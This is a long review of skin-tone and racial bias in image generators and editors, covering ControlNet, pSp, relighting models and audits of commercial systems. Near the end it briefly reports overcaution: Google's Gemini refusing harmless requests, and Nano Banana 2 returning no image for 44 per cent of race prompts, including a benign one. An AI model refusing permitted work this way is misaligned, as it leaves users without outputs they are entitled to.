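The training settings also differ between tasks. For upsampling, pSp includes a penalty for producing a face that a recognition network classifies as a different person. For sketches, the developers set this penalty to zero. That is reasonable if the sketch shows an invented person, but it removes a safeguard against changing the person's identity when the sketch is traced from a real portrait.

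### Repairing the encoder

The first repair, resampling, shows the network equal numbers of faces with and without the trait. For glasses, this meant repeating 1,268 photographs to match 24,645 others, with small shifts, stretches and reflections for variety. The second, a supervised contrastive loss, acts on the encoder's internal numbers. For a face *i*, the penalty is

−average over *p* of log [exp(**z**ᵢ · **z**ₚ / τ) / Σₓ exp(**z**ᵢ · **z**ₓ / τ)]

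Here **z** is the encoder's list of numbers for a face, *x* runs over all the other faces in the batch, *p* runs over those with the same label, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The penalty falls when faces with the same label have similar numbers and faces with different labels have dissimilar ones. The third repair runs a classifier on the finished portrait and penalises the model if the trait is missing.

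On sketches, most of the improvement comes from the simpler repairs, not from the contrastive loss that Tanjim and colleagues present as their main contribution. Resampling alone raises the score for glasses from 30 to 93. Hats also require the classifier. Adding the contrastive loss to these two repairs raises the score by at most about two points for any trait. With 150 faces per group, a difference that small could be due to chance.

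The classifier that scored the results was a different network from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the model scored well just by exploiting quirks of the training classifier. However, both classifiers had learned from the same photographs and could make the same mistakes. In the glasses test, the repaired portraits averaged 96, against 95 for real photographs, so the training may have produced features that are unusually easy for a classifier to recognise. The researchers describe the restored hats as "hat-like shapes and textures".

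A developer also has to know which trait to protect. A model repaired for baldness still left out a bald man's glasses, and one repaired for glasses still gave him hair. Protecting racial groups in this way would require racial labels, and protecting women with headscarves within each group would require further labels.

### Bags drawn as shoes

To check that the fault was not limited to pSp, Tanjim and colleagues trained pix2pix on outlines of 4,950 shoes and 50 bags. When given the outline of a bag, the network tended to fill the gap between the bag and its strap. It was treating bags like shoes, whose outlines are always filled in and which made up 99 per cent of its training pictures. In a second test, with cats as the majority and dogs as the minority, it gave the dogs cat-like fur.

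The scores are clearer for the animals than for the accessories. On FID, where lower is better, the original network scored 64 for cats and 242 for dogs. All three repairs together brought the dogs down to 177, still much worse than the cats, perhaps because repeating a few photographs doesn't add new dogs. For accessories, the network scored 202 for bags and 234 for shoes, so it did worse on shoes, the majority. FID is unreliable on test sets this small, and the filled-in straps are better evidence than these scores.

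Wang, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling biases and diversity in diverse image-to-image translation*, point out that training on matched pairs, as pix2pix does, prevents a fault common in systems trained on two separate collections of images. If the faces without make-up are mostly men and the faces with make-up are mostly women, such a system learns to turn men into women when it adds make-up. In a matched pair, the input and output show the same person, so training does not reward changing that person's gender or race. The results for glasses, bags and dogs show that pairing does not prevent every bias, since those models were all trained on pairs.

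### How ControlNet follows an outline

Many users now generate pictures from outlines with ControlNet, which lets an existing text-to-image model follow a guide image. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of captioned web images.

They first freeze the whole of Stable Diffusion, so that further training can't damage it. Then they copy the half of the network that analyses the picture, and train only the copy. A small extra network shrinks the edge map or normal map to the size that Stable Diffusion works with and feeds it to the copy, whose results go back into the frozen model. For one block of the network, the calculation is

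output = F(*x*) + Z₂(F′(*x* + Z₁(*c*)))

where *x* is the noisy picture in progress, *c* the guide image, F the frozen block and F′ its copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are "zero convolutions", simple connecting layers whose numbers all start at zero. At the start of training, the second term is therefore zero and the system behaves exactly like ordinary Stable Diffusion. As training adjusts the connections, the guide image gains influence.

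As is usual for diffusion models, the training task is to estimate the noise in a picture, here given its caption and its guide image. The developers blank out half the captions at random so that the copy learns to recognise objects from the guide image alone. For thousands of training steps, the system's pictures don't follow the guide image, and then they suddenly start to, in one example at step 6,133.

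The skin colour in a ControlNet portrait can come from the user's prompt, from the data used to train Stable Diffusion, or from the data later used to train ControlNet's copy of Stable Diffusion's layers.

### Which dataset supplies the skin

For normal maps, the second dataset probably contributes little to the generated faces. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala trained their first normal-map version on 25,452 pictures, roughly 200,000 times fewer than the collection behind Stable Diffusion. The pictures came from *DIODE*, a set of laser scans that Vasiljevic, Kolkin and colleagues (2019) made of offices, homes, lecture halls, streets, car parks and woods in three cities. Each scan took about 11 minutes, and the researchers chose times when they could avoid much movement. The scanner recorded shape before colour, so the two could differ if someone walked past, and the researchers removed mismatched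 pictures by hand.

A collection made like this can contain few people and probably has hardly any close portraits. It could teach the copy how a surface turns towards or away from the camera, but not much about which skin colour goes with which face. When a user supplies the normal map of a face and a prompt that doesn't mention skin colour, the colour must come mostly from Stable Diffusion. This is an inference from how the two datasets were made, since the ControlNet paper doesn't test it. The copy also starts with all of Stable Diffusion's associations, and training on about 25,000 pictures of rooms, streets and woods would not necessarily remove them.

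The argument is weaker for the other versions. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala trained the normal-map model further on rougher maps computed from another network's depth estimates, and they don't say where the original pictures came from. The edge-map version learned from three million internet images with captions from the websites. The images must include many people, so this version could have learned its own links between hair, clothes and skin. The developers varied the edge detector's thresholds at random, which should at least make sparse lines a less reliable sign of dark skin.

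The prompt can specify the person's skin colour, but often it doesn't. The paper's default prompt is "a professional, detailed, high-quality image", which doesn't describe the person, though "professional" could favour some kinds of people. An automatic mode generates a picture from this prompt, uses another network to caption it, and then uses the caption as the prompt for a second picture. If the caption mentions the person's appearance, details that the model filled in for the first picture become part of the prompt for the second.

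Guidance may also add a skew. The default strength of 7 corresponds to *w* = 6 in the formula given earlier, and Pfrommer and colleagues found that stronger guidance could make one of two equally common options dominate. When ControlNet has no prompt, supplying the guide image to both noise estimates cancels the guidance, while supplying it to only one makes the guidance very strong. The developers compromised by weakening the guidance by different amounts in different layers. Anyone who counts skin colours in ControlNet's output needs to record these settings along with the two datasets.

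In the developers' own tests, twelve people ranked pictures made from 20 hand-drawn sketches for quality and for fidelity to the sketch. These tests could not have revealed a problem with skin colour, because a portrait with any skin colour can follow every line of a sketch.

In *SaveFace*, a student project at Stanford University, Khetan, Iyer and Sieh say that ControlNet with edge maps usually keeps a person's pose but can drastically change their skin colour, features, hairstyle or apparent gender. They give examples but don't measure skin tone or count how often it changes, so the claim still needs testing. They also tried adding colour to the guide image, for instance by filling the face with its average colour. This is a sensible remedy for portraits of real people because it supplies information the outline lacks. Of the four systems they compared, their model still produced the pictures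 least similar to the originals, possibly because they had stopped training too early.

### When the light takes the blame

Research on three-dimensional faces provides better measurements of how systems confuse shape, light and skin colour. According to Feng and colleagues, systems that build a digital head from a photograph tend to represent dark skin as light skin under dim light if their prior comes from light-skinned people.

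A method can estimate a face's shape well and still get its skin tone wrong. DECA is one of the best methods for recovering the shape of a face, but of the six methods that Feng and colleagues tested, it had the largest error on the darkest skin (84° of ITA). If DECA can miss skin tone by that much when it has a full-colour photograph, a normal map alone can hardly determine it.

Feng and colleagues' system, TRUST, passes its estimate of the scene's brightness to the part of the network that predicts albedo. During training, a penalty also discourages the system from assigning different light to two faces in the same photograph. If the light is the same and one face is darker, the difference has to be in the skin. Feng and colleagues point out that this works only when the photograph shows people with different skin tones.

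They measured unevenness by the standard deviation of the errors across six skin types. The table shows what each part contributed.

| Version of TRUST | Unevenness across skin types |
|---|---|
| Light estimated from the face only | 6.6° |
| Brightness estimated from the scene | 11.1° |
| Scene brightness, passed to the albedo network | 6.6° |
| Scene brightness, with the same-light penalty | 3.5° |
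| Both additions | 2.6° |

Estimating the brightness from the scene made the results less even when it was the only change. Passing the estimate to the albedo network undid that effect, and adding the same-light penalty made the results much more even than before. The face data had a larger effect, as the complete system's unevenness was about 15° with the older face model, which was built from white subjects, and below 3° with the balanced model.

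Only TRUST's balanced prior carries over to normal maps, because a normal map shows no scene light to estimate. The prior would also achieve less there. TRUST could combine it with the colours in a photograph, but a generator working from shape alone has nothing to correct a wrong guess about an individual. Balanced training would spread the errors more evenly among groups but would not remove them.

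### Generators that lighten the skin underneath

A generator can learn the same confusion between skin tone and lighting from another network. In *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias*, Zeng and Kalantari (2024) studied NeRFFaceLighting, which generates three-dimensional faces that a user can relight. It multiplies an albedo image by a shading image, which should let the user change the lighting without changing the skin tone. But the albedo images came out too light, and lighting copied from a photograph of a dark-skinned person darkened a fair-skinned face.

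NeRFFaceLighting uses a separate network to estimate the light in each training photograph as nine numbers. Zeng and Kalantari sorted 50,000 FFHQ photographs into fair, medium, tan and dark skin and examined the light estimates for 100 from each group. The estimates for dark-skinned people clustered separately. The network had partly mistaken dark skin for dim light, and its estimates of the light's direction differed too. The discriminator therefore learned to associate certain lighting with dark skin. The generator could pass the discriminator by darkening faces through the shading, so training did little to push it towards dark albedo.

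The finished pictures could therefore match the training photographs even though the underlying skin colour was wrong. An auditor who only counted skin colours in the output would not notice the fault until the lighting changed.

Zeng and Kalantari corrected the light estimates instead of the photographs. They divided all nine numbers by the first, which removes overall brightness, and then adjusted the rest for dark-skinned people:

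corrected value = (value − dark mean) / dark spread × other spread + other mean

This adjustment gives the estimates for dark-skinned people the same average and spread as those for everyone else. It assumes that photographers light both groups alike, which is plausible for a large web collection. If they don't, the adjustment could erase a real difference.

In tests with 100 fair-skinned faces under 100 lights each, the worst score for keeping the skin tone rose from 0.44 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The average rose only from 0.970 to 0.975, so the correction mainly helps in the worst cases. To check the albedo, the researchers compared the mix of skin tones with that of EG3D, the generator on which NeRFFaceLighting builds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two mixes differ, fell from 0.0043 to 0.0029. If EG3D's faces were 90 per cent lighter-skinned and 10 per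 cent darker-skinned, a divergence of 0.0043 would mean that the darker share had dropped to about 7.4 per cent, and 0.0029 that it had dropped to about 7.8 per cent. The study used four skin tones, so these figures only indicate the scale, but they suggest a modest improvement. Even a perfect correction would only restore EG3D's mix of skin tones, including any skew it already had.

Zeng and Kalantari used the same face photographs in every version they compared, so the difference came from the light estimates. Estimated normal maps could cause a similar problem. A developer could balance the portraits perfectly across groups and still train on maps that are less accurate for one group.

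### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the racial mix of the training data for a face generator that works from edges or normal maps. The closest attempt is *fair psp*, which applies Tanjim and colleagues' fixes for bias to the seven racial groups in FairFace. It covers only upsampling, and support for sketches is planned but not yet added.

Researchers already have most of what they would need. The three FairFace sets that Maluleke and colleagues used, with 20, 50 and 80 per cent Black faces, each contain 12,000 photographs, so dataset size would not affect a comparison between them. An edge detector and a normal estimator could produce an edge map and a normal map from every photograph. Researchers would then train the same networks on each set and test them on maps of people who appear in none of the three sets, with equal numbers from both groups.

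Before training any generator, researchers should train a classifier on the maps themselves, unlike Tanjim's, to measure how well a network can use lines or shape to distinguish the groups. If the classifier did no better than chance, a generator that samples properly should produce about 20, 50 and 80 per cent Black faces when trained on those proportions, regardless of who is in the input. A generator that always returns the most probable face should switch from almost no Black faces to almost all as their share of the training data rises. If the classifier did well, the training mix should matter less, and any large effect would suggest that the generator was not using evidence in the input, as happened with pSp and glasses.

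Researchers should also check whether skin colour has leaked into normal maps. Feng and colleagues' test set contains 206 scanned heads, with shape and skin recorded separately, so a researcher could render one head with several skin colours under the same light and run the normal estimator on each picture. Because the shape and light stay the same, any difference between the maps would have to come from skin colour.

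Testing ControlNet requires a larger experiment because the base model and the ControlNet each have their own training data. Retraining Stable Diffusion would cost far too much, so the researchers would use a small diffusion model of faces instead. They would train one base model on the 20 per cent set and another on the 80 per cent set, then train two ControlNets for each base, one on each set. The two mismatched combinations would be the most informative. If a base trained on few Black faces still produced few after its ControlNet had been trained on many, the skin colour would be coming from the base, and balancing only the ControlNet's smaller dataset would not help.

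An easier version of this test needs no training. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala found that a trained ControlNet also works with models adapted from Stable Diffusion. Someone could attach the same normal-map ControlNet to several of these models, use the same maps, prompts and starting noise, and compare the skin colours in the results. This would show whether the base model affects skin colour, but not why, because the adapted models differ in style as well as in the people in their training images.

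In either version, the researchers should run each map through the system many times, with no prompt, with a neutral prompt and with one that names a skin colour. They would record skin tone and perceived race separately, and check whether glasses, hairstyles and headscarves visible in the map also appeared in the output. They would also need maps of many different people, because a thousand outputs from ten maps would mostly describe those ten people. With a thousand outputs from a thousand maps, they could measure a share near 50 per cent to within about three percentage points.

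## Audits of image generators and editors in use

Outsiders can audit a commercial image generator by sending it prompts or portraits and measuring the outputs, but they can't retrain it on a different mix of photographs. An audit can show that a system lightens people's skin or rarely depicts a group, but it seldom shows why. Most companies keep their training photographs secret, so an auditor can't tell whether the system copied a skew in the photographs or amplified it.

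Product rules also affect the output, since a chatbot may rewrite the user's prompt, add hidden instructions or refuse the request. Auditors avoid most of these rules when they test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) audited 27 generators, fixing the random seeds of the open-weight models but testing the commercial ones at their deployed defaults, including any such rules.

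### Editors that lighten people's skin

An image editor changes a photograph according to a written request, such as "make this person a surgeon". The photograph shows the person's skin in full colour, so the editor's prior should hardly matter. An editor that changes the skin anyway fails to use information in the photograph, as pSp did when it removed people's glasses.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested three open-weight editors: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They chose 84 portraits from FairFace, one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They ran every portrait through each editor with 20 different requests, producing 5,040 edited pictures in total. Ten requests were to show the person in a job, such as chief executive, surgeon or cleaner. The other ten were to show the person in a situation,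 such as using a wheelchair, being thirty years older or receiving free food. None of the requests mentioned race, skin colour or gender.

Two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each edited picture with the original. They rated the skin as lighter in 62 to 71 per cent of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people, 54 per cent for East Asian people and 44 per cent for White people. The table shows how often the models rated an edited picture as showing at least an ambiguous change of race.

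| Group in the original | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The editors almost never changed the race of White people, but the group whose race changed most differed from editor to editor. Some of those differences may come from the choice of portraits, because each group has only twelve and one unusual photograph affects a twelfth of the group's results.

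The editors lightened White people's portraits too, which suggests that part of the effect is general brightening, perhaps because the editors relight snapshots to look like professional portraits. If they only shifted everyone towards an average complexion, they would tend to darken the palest faces. Pale skin also has less room to become lighter, which could explain some of the gap of about 30 percentage points between White people and Black or Indian people.

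The AI judges' scores probably overstated the lightening. When the two scores differed by one step, the published formula rounded the average up. A picture therefore counted as lightened if one judge scored it as unchanged and the other as slightly lighter, but as unchanged if the second score was slightly darker. The judges' instructions also stated the person's race, which could have influenced their scores, since Cook and colleagues found that perceived race affects how people judge skin tone.

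Seo and colleagues had 30 people rate 500 of the pictures, three people to each picture. On a scale where 3 means no change and 4 means slightly lighter, their average scores for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22. The AI judges gave the same pictures 3.46 to 3.64, so people saw about a third as much lightening as the AI judges did. The human scores still differed significantly between racial groups, in the same direction as the AI scores. The evidence that the editors treat racial groups unequally is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

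Their supplementary test of gender is less convincing. They report that two of the editors followed gender stereotypes about jobs in 84 and 86 per cent of cases, but most of the 50 prompts contained a pronoun that matched the stereotype, as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases". An editor that drew a man in response may have been following the prompt.

Seo and colleagues describe a drift towards lighter or whiter-looking people but don't claim to know its cause. They say that finding the cause would require experiments that vary the training data, the later tuning and the method of generation.

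### Who appears when the prompt describes nobody

A prompt such as "a person" resembles the experiments on random faces, because it gives the generator almost no information about skin colour. Balestrio (2026) used four such prompts in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, also known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 each generated 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200. Software labelled the faces by race and gender and measured their skin colour.

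| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Black | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Labelled female | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Fitzpatrick type I or II (lightest) | 55% | 92% |
| Fitzpatrick type IV to VI (darkest) | 15% | 0.3% |

The two systems produced similar results for race but completely different results for gender. Gender also varied with the wording of the prompt, with GPT Image 1.5 producing 99 per cent men for "a human being" and 73 per cent women for "someone". Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected an older male bias while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its web data, but offers no evidence about how either company trained its model.

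The race labels don't match the skin measurements well. About 15 per cent of Gemini's faces had skin of type IV or darker, yet the software labelled only 4 per cent as anything but white. The mismatch is reversed for GPT Image 1.5, where the software labelled 38 faces as Black but only about four of all 1,600 had skin of type IV or darker. Either the labels are wrong or the colour correction applied before measurement made some faces too light. Such errors could shift the 96 per cent figure by several points, but the true mix is unlikely to be balanced.

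Many different training mixes could also produce this result. If 60 per cent of the people in a training collection were white, a system that always drew the most probable kind of person would produce nearly all white faces. Strong guidance could have a similar effect.

In a student thesis described by Harvard College, Sood found the same split between the companies. OpenAI's earlier GPT-Image-1 defaulted to a young white man and Nano Banana to a young white woman. When Sood specified one trait, such as gender, the model kept its defaults for the others. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of pictures of people at work, found that every model tested favoured white faces, whether the prompts were in English or German.

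However, some generators have a different default. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tested three with 150 prompts that named a job, a US place or a surname, and generated 100 pictures for each prompt. Compared with US census shares, Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo under-represented them and produced many Asian faces. The choice of reference population affects these comparisons.

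All three generators under-represented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 faces classified as Black in about 15,000 pictures. Its share of Black faces was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5 per cent, including "A person from Baltimore". That prompt contained evidence about race, and the model made too little use of it. The Black faces from the three generators also resembled one another more than the faces of other groups did.

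Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census overall but had the darkest and most varied skin tones, so an auditor could rank it worst or best depending on the measure. The Black faces it generated had an average lightness of 31.5 on the CIELAB scale, against 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast.

*EmergencyBias* (2026) scored seven newer generators on how unevenly they depicted gender, age and skin tone when the prompt specified none of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was the least uneven overall, with a score of 17.6, and the open-weight Qwen-Image-2512 was the most uneven, with 37.1. Gender was the most uneven trait, and all three traits were more uneven in emergency scenes than in ordinary ones.

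Bias also varies with the format of the picture. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, found biased content in 25.9 per cent of photographs generated by commercial models. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Their measure covers social stereotypes generally, not skin colour alone. Even so, most of the audits described here could have missed some of the bias because they tested only photographs or portraits.

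### Words that change skin colour

Words in a prompt can act as clues to skin colour, as hair and clothes in an outline can. If a word is associated with a skin colour in the training photographs, the generator may use that association even when the word has nothing to do with skin.

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, tested this with 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, poverty, tattoos, religions and ethnic minorities. They prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion for a front-facing colour photo in daylight of a person with each identity, and generated 50 pictures per prompt. They compared these with pictures from a plain prompt for "a person". The table gives average skin lightness on the CIELAB scale.

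| Identity in the prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| All stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Disabilities | 69.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Ethnic minorities | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that newer versions associate stigma more strongly with dark skin, but comparison with the plain "person" prompt, which names no stigma, supports this only for some identities. Skin in the plain prompt's images darkened by 8.5 units between version 1.5 and XL, and in XL the average stigmatised person was less than one unit darker than the plain "person". People with disabilities were slightly lighter. Poverty had a large effect, about 20 units in XL, though this comes from a single prompt. Black people also became much darker, with skin lightness falling from 45.9 in version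 2.1 to 32.7 in XL.

Skin tones also became more uniform. For the plain prompt, the average difference from the typical skin colour fell from 8.0 in version 1.5 to 4.8 in XL, on a scale where viewers can barely distinguish skin colours less than 5 apart. Yet in an earlier user study that Wilson and colleagues cite, people much preferred XL's pictures to those of version 2.1. People can therefore prefer a model with less variety, just as raters judged truncated faces more realistic.

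Comparing the three versions does not isolate the effect of training data. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 were both trained on images from the web collection LAION-5B, but the plain prompt produced much darker skin in 2.1. The developers had replaced the component that processes the prompt and loosened the filter for explicit images, and either change could have contributed. For XL, they also changed the size of the network and the training procedure.

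Another word in the prompt can override an explicit request for a skin colour. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested three open-weight generators with prompts that named one of six skin tones and varied the hair, clothes, lighting and background. Human annotators judged that the models produced the requested tone in only 56 to 61 per cent of pictures. Stable Diffusion XL had trouble with dark skin, often making it too light, while FLUX.1-dev had trouble with light skin.

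With FLUX.1-dev, mentioning braided hair tended to darken the skin even when the prompt asked for pale skin, though Lu shows only an example and gives no count. The model produced pale skin in 49 of the 200 pictures that should have had it. It succeeded in 33 of the 40 pictures whose prompts mentioned snow or night-time, but in only 16 of the other 160 (10 per cent). Part of this difference may come from the lighting, since moonlight and snow can make skin look paler, although the annotators tried to judge the person's true skin tone.

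Lu attributes these effects to associations in the training photographs, such as braids with darker skin. This is plausible and matches the earlier theoretical example in which a hairstyle changed the probable skin colour. But Lu did not count braids or skin tones in the training data, which would test this directly.

Maurya et al. (2026) used three commercial systems to generate more than 2,500 portraits of people in 210 occupations, varying how the prompts described income. High-income wording consistently produced lighter skin. The shift was larger for GPT-5 Image-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than for Grok-2 Image.

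### An audit with searchable training data

Stable Diffusion is a rare case in which auditors can look up the training pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used a search tool to compare its output with LAION. They studied gender in 62 occupations, not skin colour. For each occupation they took 500 training pictures whose captions named the job, and generated 500 new ones from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as

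amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. If women make up 25 per cent of engineers in training and 10 per cent in the output, the result is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

Amplification appeared strong, averaging 12.57 points over all jobs and prompts, but the training captions were quite different from the prompts. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. For female mechanics, 68 per cent of captions mentioned gender, against 30 per cent for male mechanics. Training pictures with plain captions such as "a mechanic" therefore showed a smaller share of women than training pictures of mechanics as a whole.

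A prompt that doesn't mention gender resembles the captions that don't mention it, so a model that copied its training data faithfully would also produce a smaller share of women than the data contains overall. In Seshadri and colleagues' example, women were 25 per cent of all the engineers in the training data, but only 10 per cent of those whose captions didn't mention gender and 10 per cent of those the model generated.

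The same word could also mean different things in captions and prompts. Many training captions with the word "president" referred to the heads of companies or associations, while the model usually drew a national leader. To correct for both problems, Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to the prompts.

| Training pictures compared with the output | Average amplification (percentage points) |
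|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

Using the training captions as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. That figure is misleadingly low because many captions state the person's gender, and the model followed them 98 per cent of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Even those captions often describe clothes or activities that hint at gender, so they leave the model less to fill in than a short prompt does.

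Caption wording explains about two thirds of the apparent amplification with ordinary prompts. The rest depended heavily on the prompt's phrasing. After both corrections, 1.1 points remained for "a photo of the face of" and 8.7 for "a portrait photo of". The model may actually amplify the imbalance for some prompts, or the captions may still differ from the prompts in ways the corrections missed.

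The same thing could happen with skin colour. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of doctors, of whom 800 are white and 200 are Black. If captions mention race for half of the Black doctors but only 5 per cent of the white ones, the captions that don't mention race cover 760 white doctors and 100 Black ones. A model that reproduced the data perfectly would show Black doctors in about 12 per cent of its pictures for the prompt "a doctor", although they make up 20 per cent of the doctors in the data. Adding photographs of Black doctors would do little to change this if the captions named their race. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts that people use.

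### Correcting the output by instruction

If retraining is too expensive, a user or company can try to correct the output by adding words to the prompt. Seo and colleagues tested this on FLUX.2-dev, the editor that changed people's perceived race most. Gemini 3 Flash described each person's features from the original photograph, such as skin tone, face shape and hair, without using racial labels. One description began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". The researchers put this description before the editing request and left everything else the same.

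The score for race change, which runs from 1 (same race) to 5 (complete change), reportedly fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These numbers can't all apply to the full set of pictures. The average score before the correction was 1.62, so it could fall by at most 0.62, but the reported falls average 0.87 across the seven groups, which were almost equal in size. The direction of the change is more credible than its size, because the human raters also saw less race change with the descriptions.

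The descriptions lowered the editor's score for carrying out the requested edit by an average of 0.43 points. Seo and colleagues also object that this remedy leaves the work to the users whose portraits are most likely to change, and argue that editors should preserve a person's appearance by default.

Other results suggest that prompt wording is a weak remedy for bias. In the study by Maurya et al., instructions added to the prompts only modestly reduced the effect of income on skin colour. The generators that Lu tested often got the skin tone wrong even though every prompt named it. Further training on 7,299 pictures labelled by skin tone raised Stable Diffusion XL's success rate only from 61.1 to 64.8 per cent. About three quarters of those pictures were generated with FLUX.1-dev.

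The best-known attempt to add diversity after training was in Google's Gemini chatbot, and it failed publicly. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it had drawn German soldiers of 1943 with dark skin, which Wilson and colleagues cite as a factual error. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the exact mechanism, but outside researchers suspected that the chatbot added ethnic or gender terms to users' prompts.

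Conservative critics, including Elon Musk, accused Google of building a political bias against white people into the product. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, argued instead in Time magazine that the company had done too little ethical analysis and should have anticipated the different ways people would use the system. Both sides agreed that the images of soldiers were wrong, but disagreed about whether Google should have tried to diversify its pictures at all.

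Bayes' rule helps explain the mistake. Suppose the prior odds of darker skin are 1 to 9, and the description "German soldier in 1943" fits lighter-skinned people a thousand times as often as darker-skinned people. The odds of darker skin are then 1 to 9,000. Making the prior odds even would make them 1 to 1,000, so almost all the soldiers would still have light skin. For a prompt with no evidence about skin, the same change would raise the share of people with darker skin from 10 to 50 per cent.

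An instruction that adds an ethnic group to the prompt works differently, because it sets the person's appearance regardless of what the rest of the prompt implies. To avoid errors like the one with the soldiers, a system must first determine whether the prompt leaves the person's appearance open. That is easy for "a person" and harder for "a medieval merchant", where the answer depends on the place and on disputed history.

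The correction also has to carry over to later products. Balestrio tested Google's newer model almost two years after the pause and found that nearly all the faces it generated were white. The test used Google's programming interface. The chatbot may add its own instructions, so these results don't show what its users saw.

Companies can also avoid producing a wrong picture by having their models refuse prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0 per cent of prompts about race and 21.2 per cent of all prompts, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3 per cent. One of the refused prompts asked for Persian people "described in terms of their social and cultural outlook", which contains nothing violent or sexual. Each model's average bias score covers only the prompts it answered, so a lower score for Nano Banana 2 would not show that it was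 less biased.
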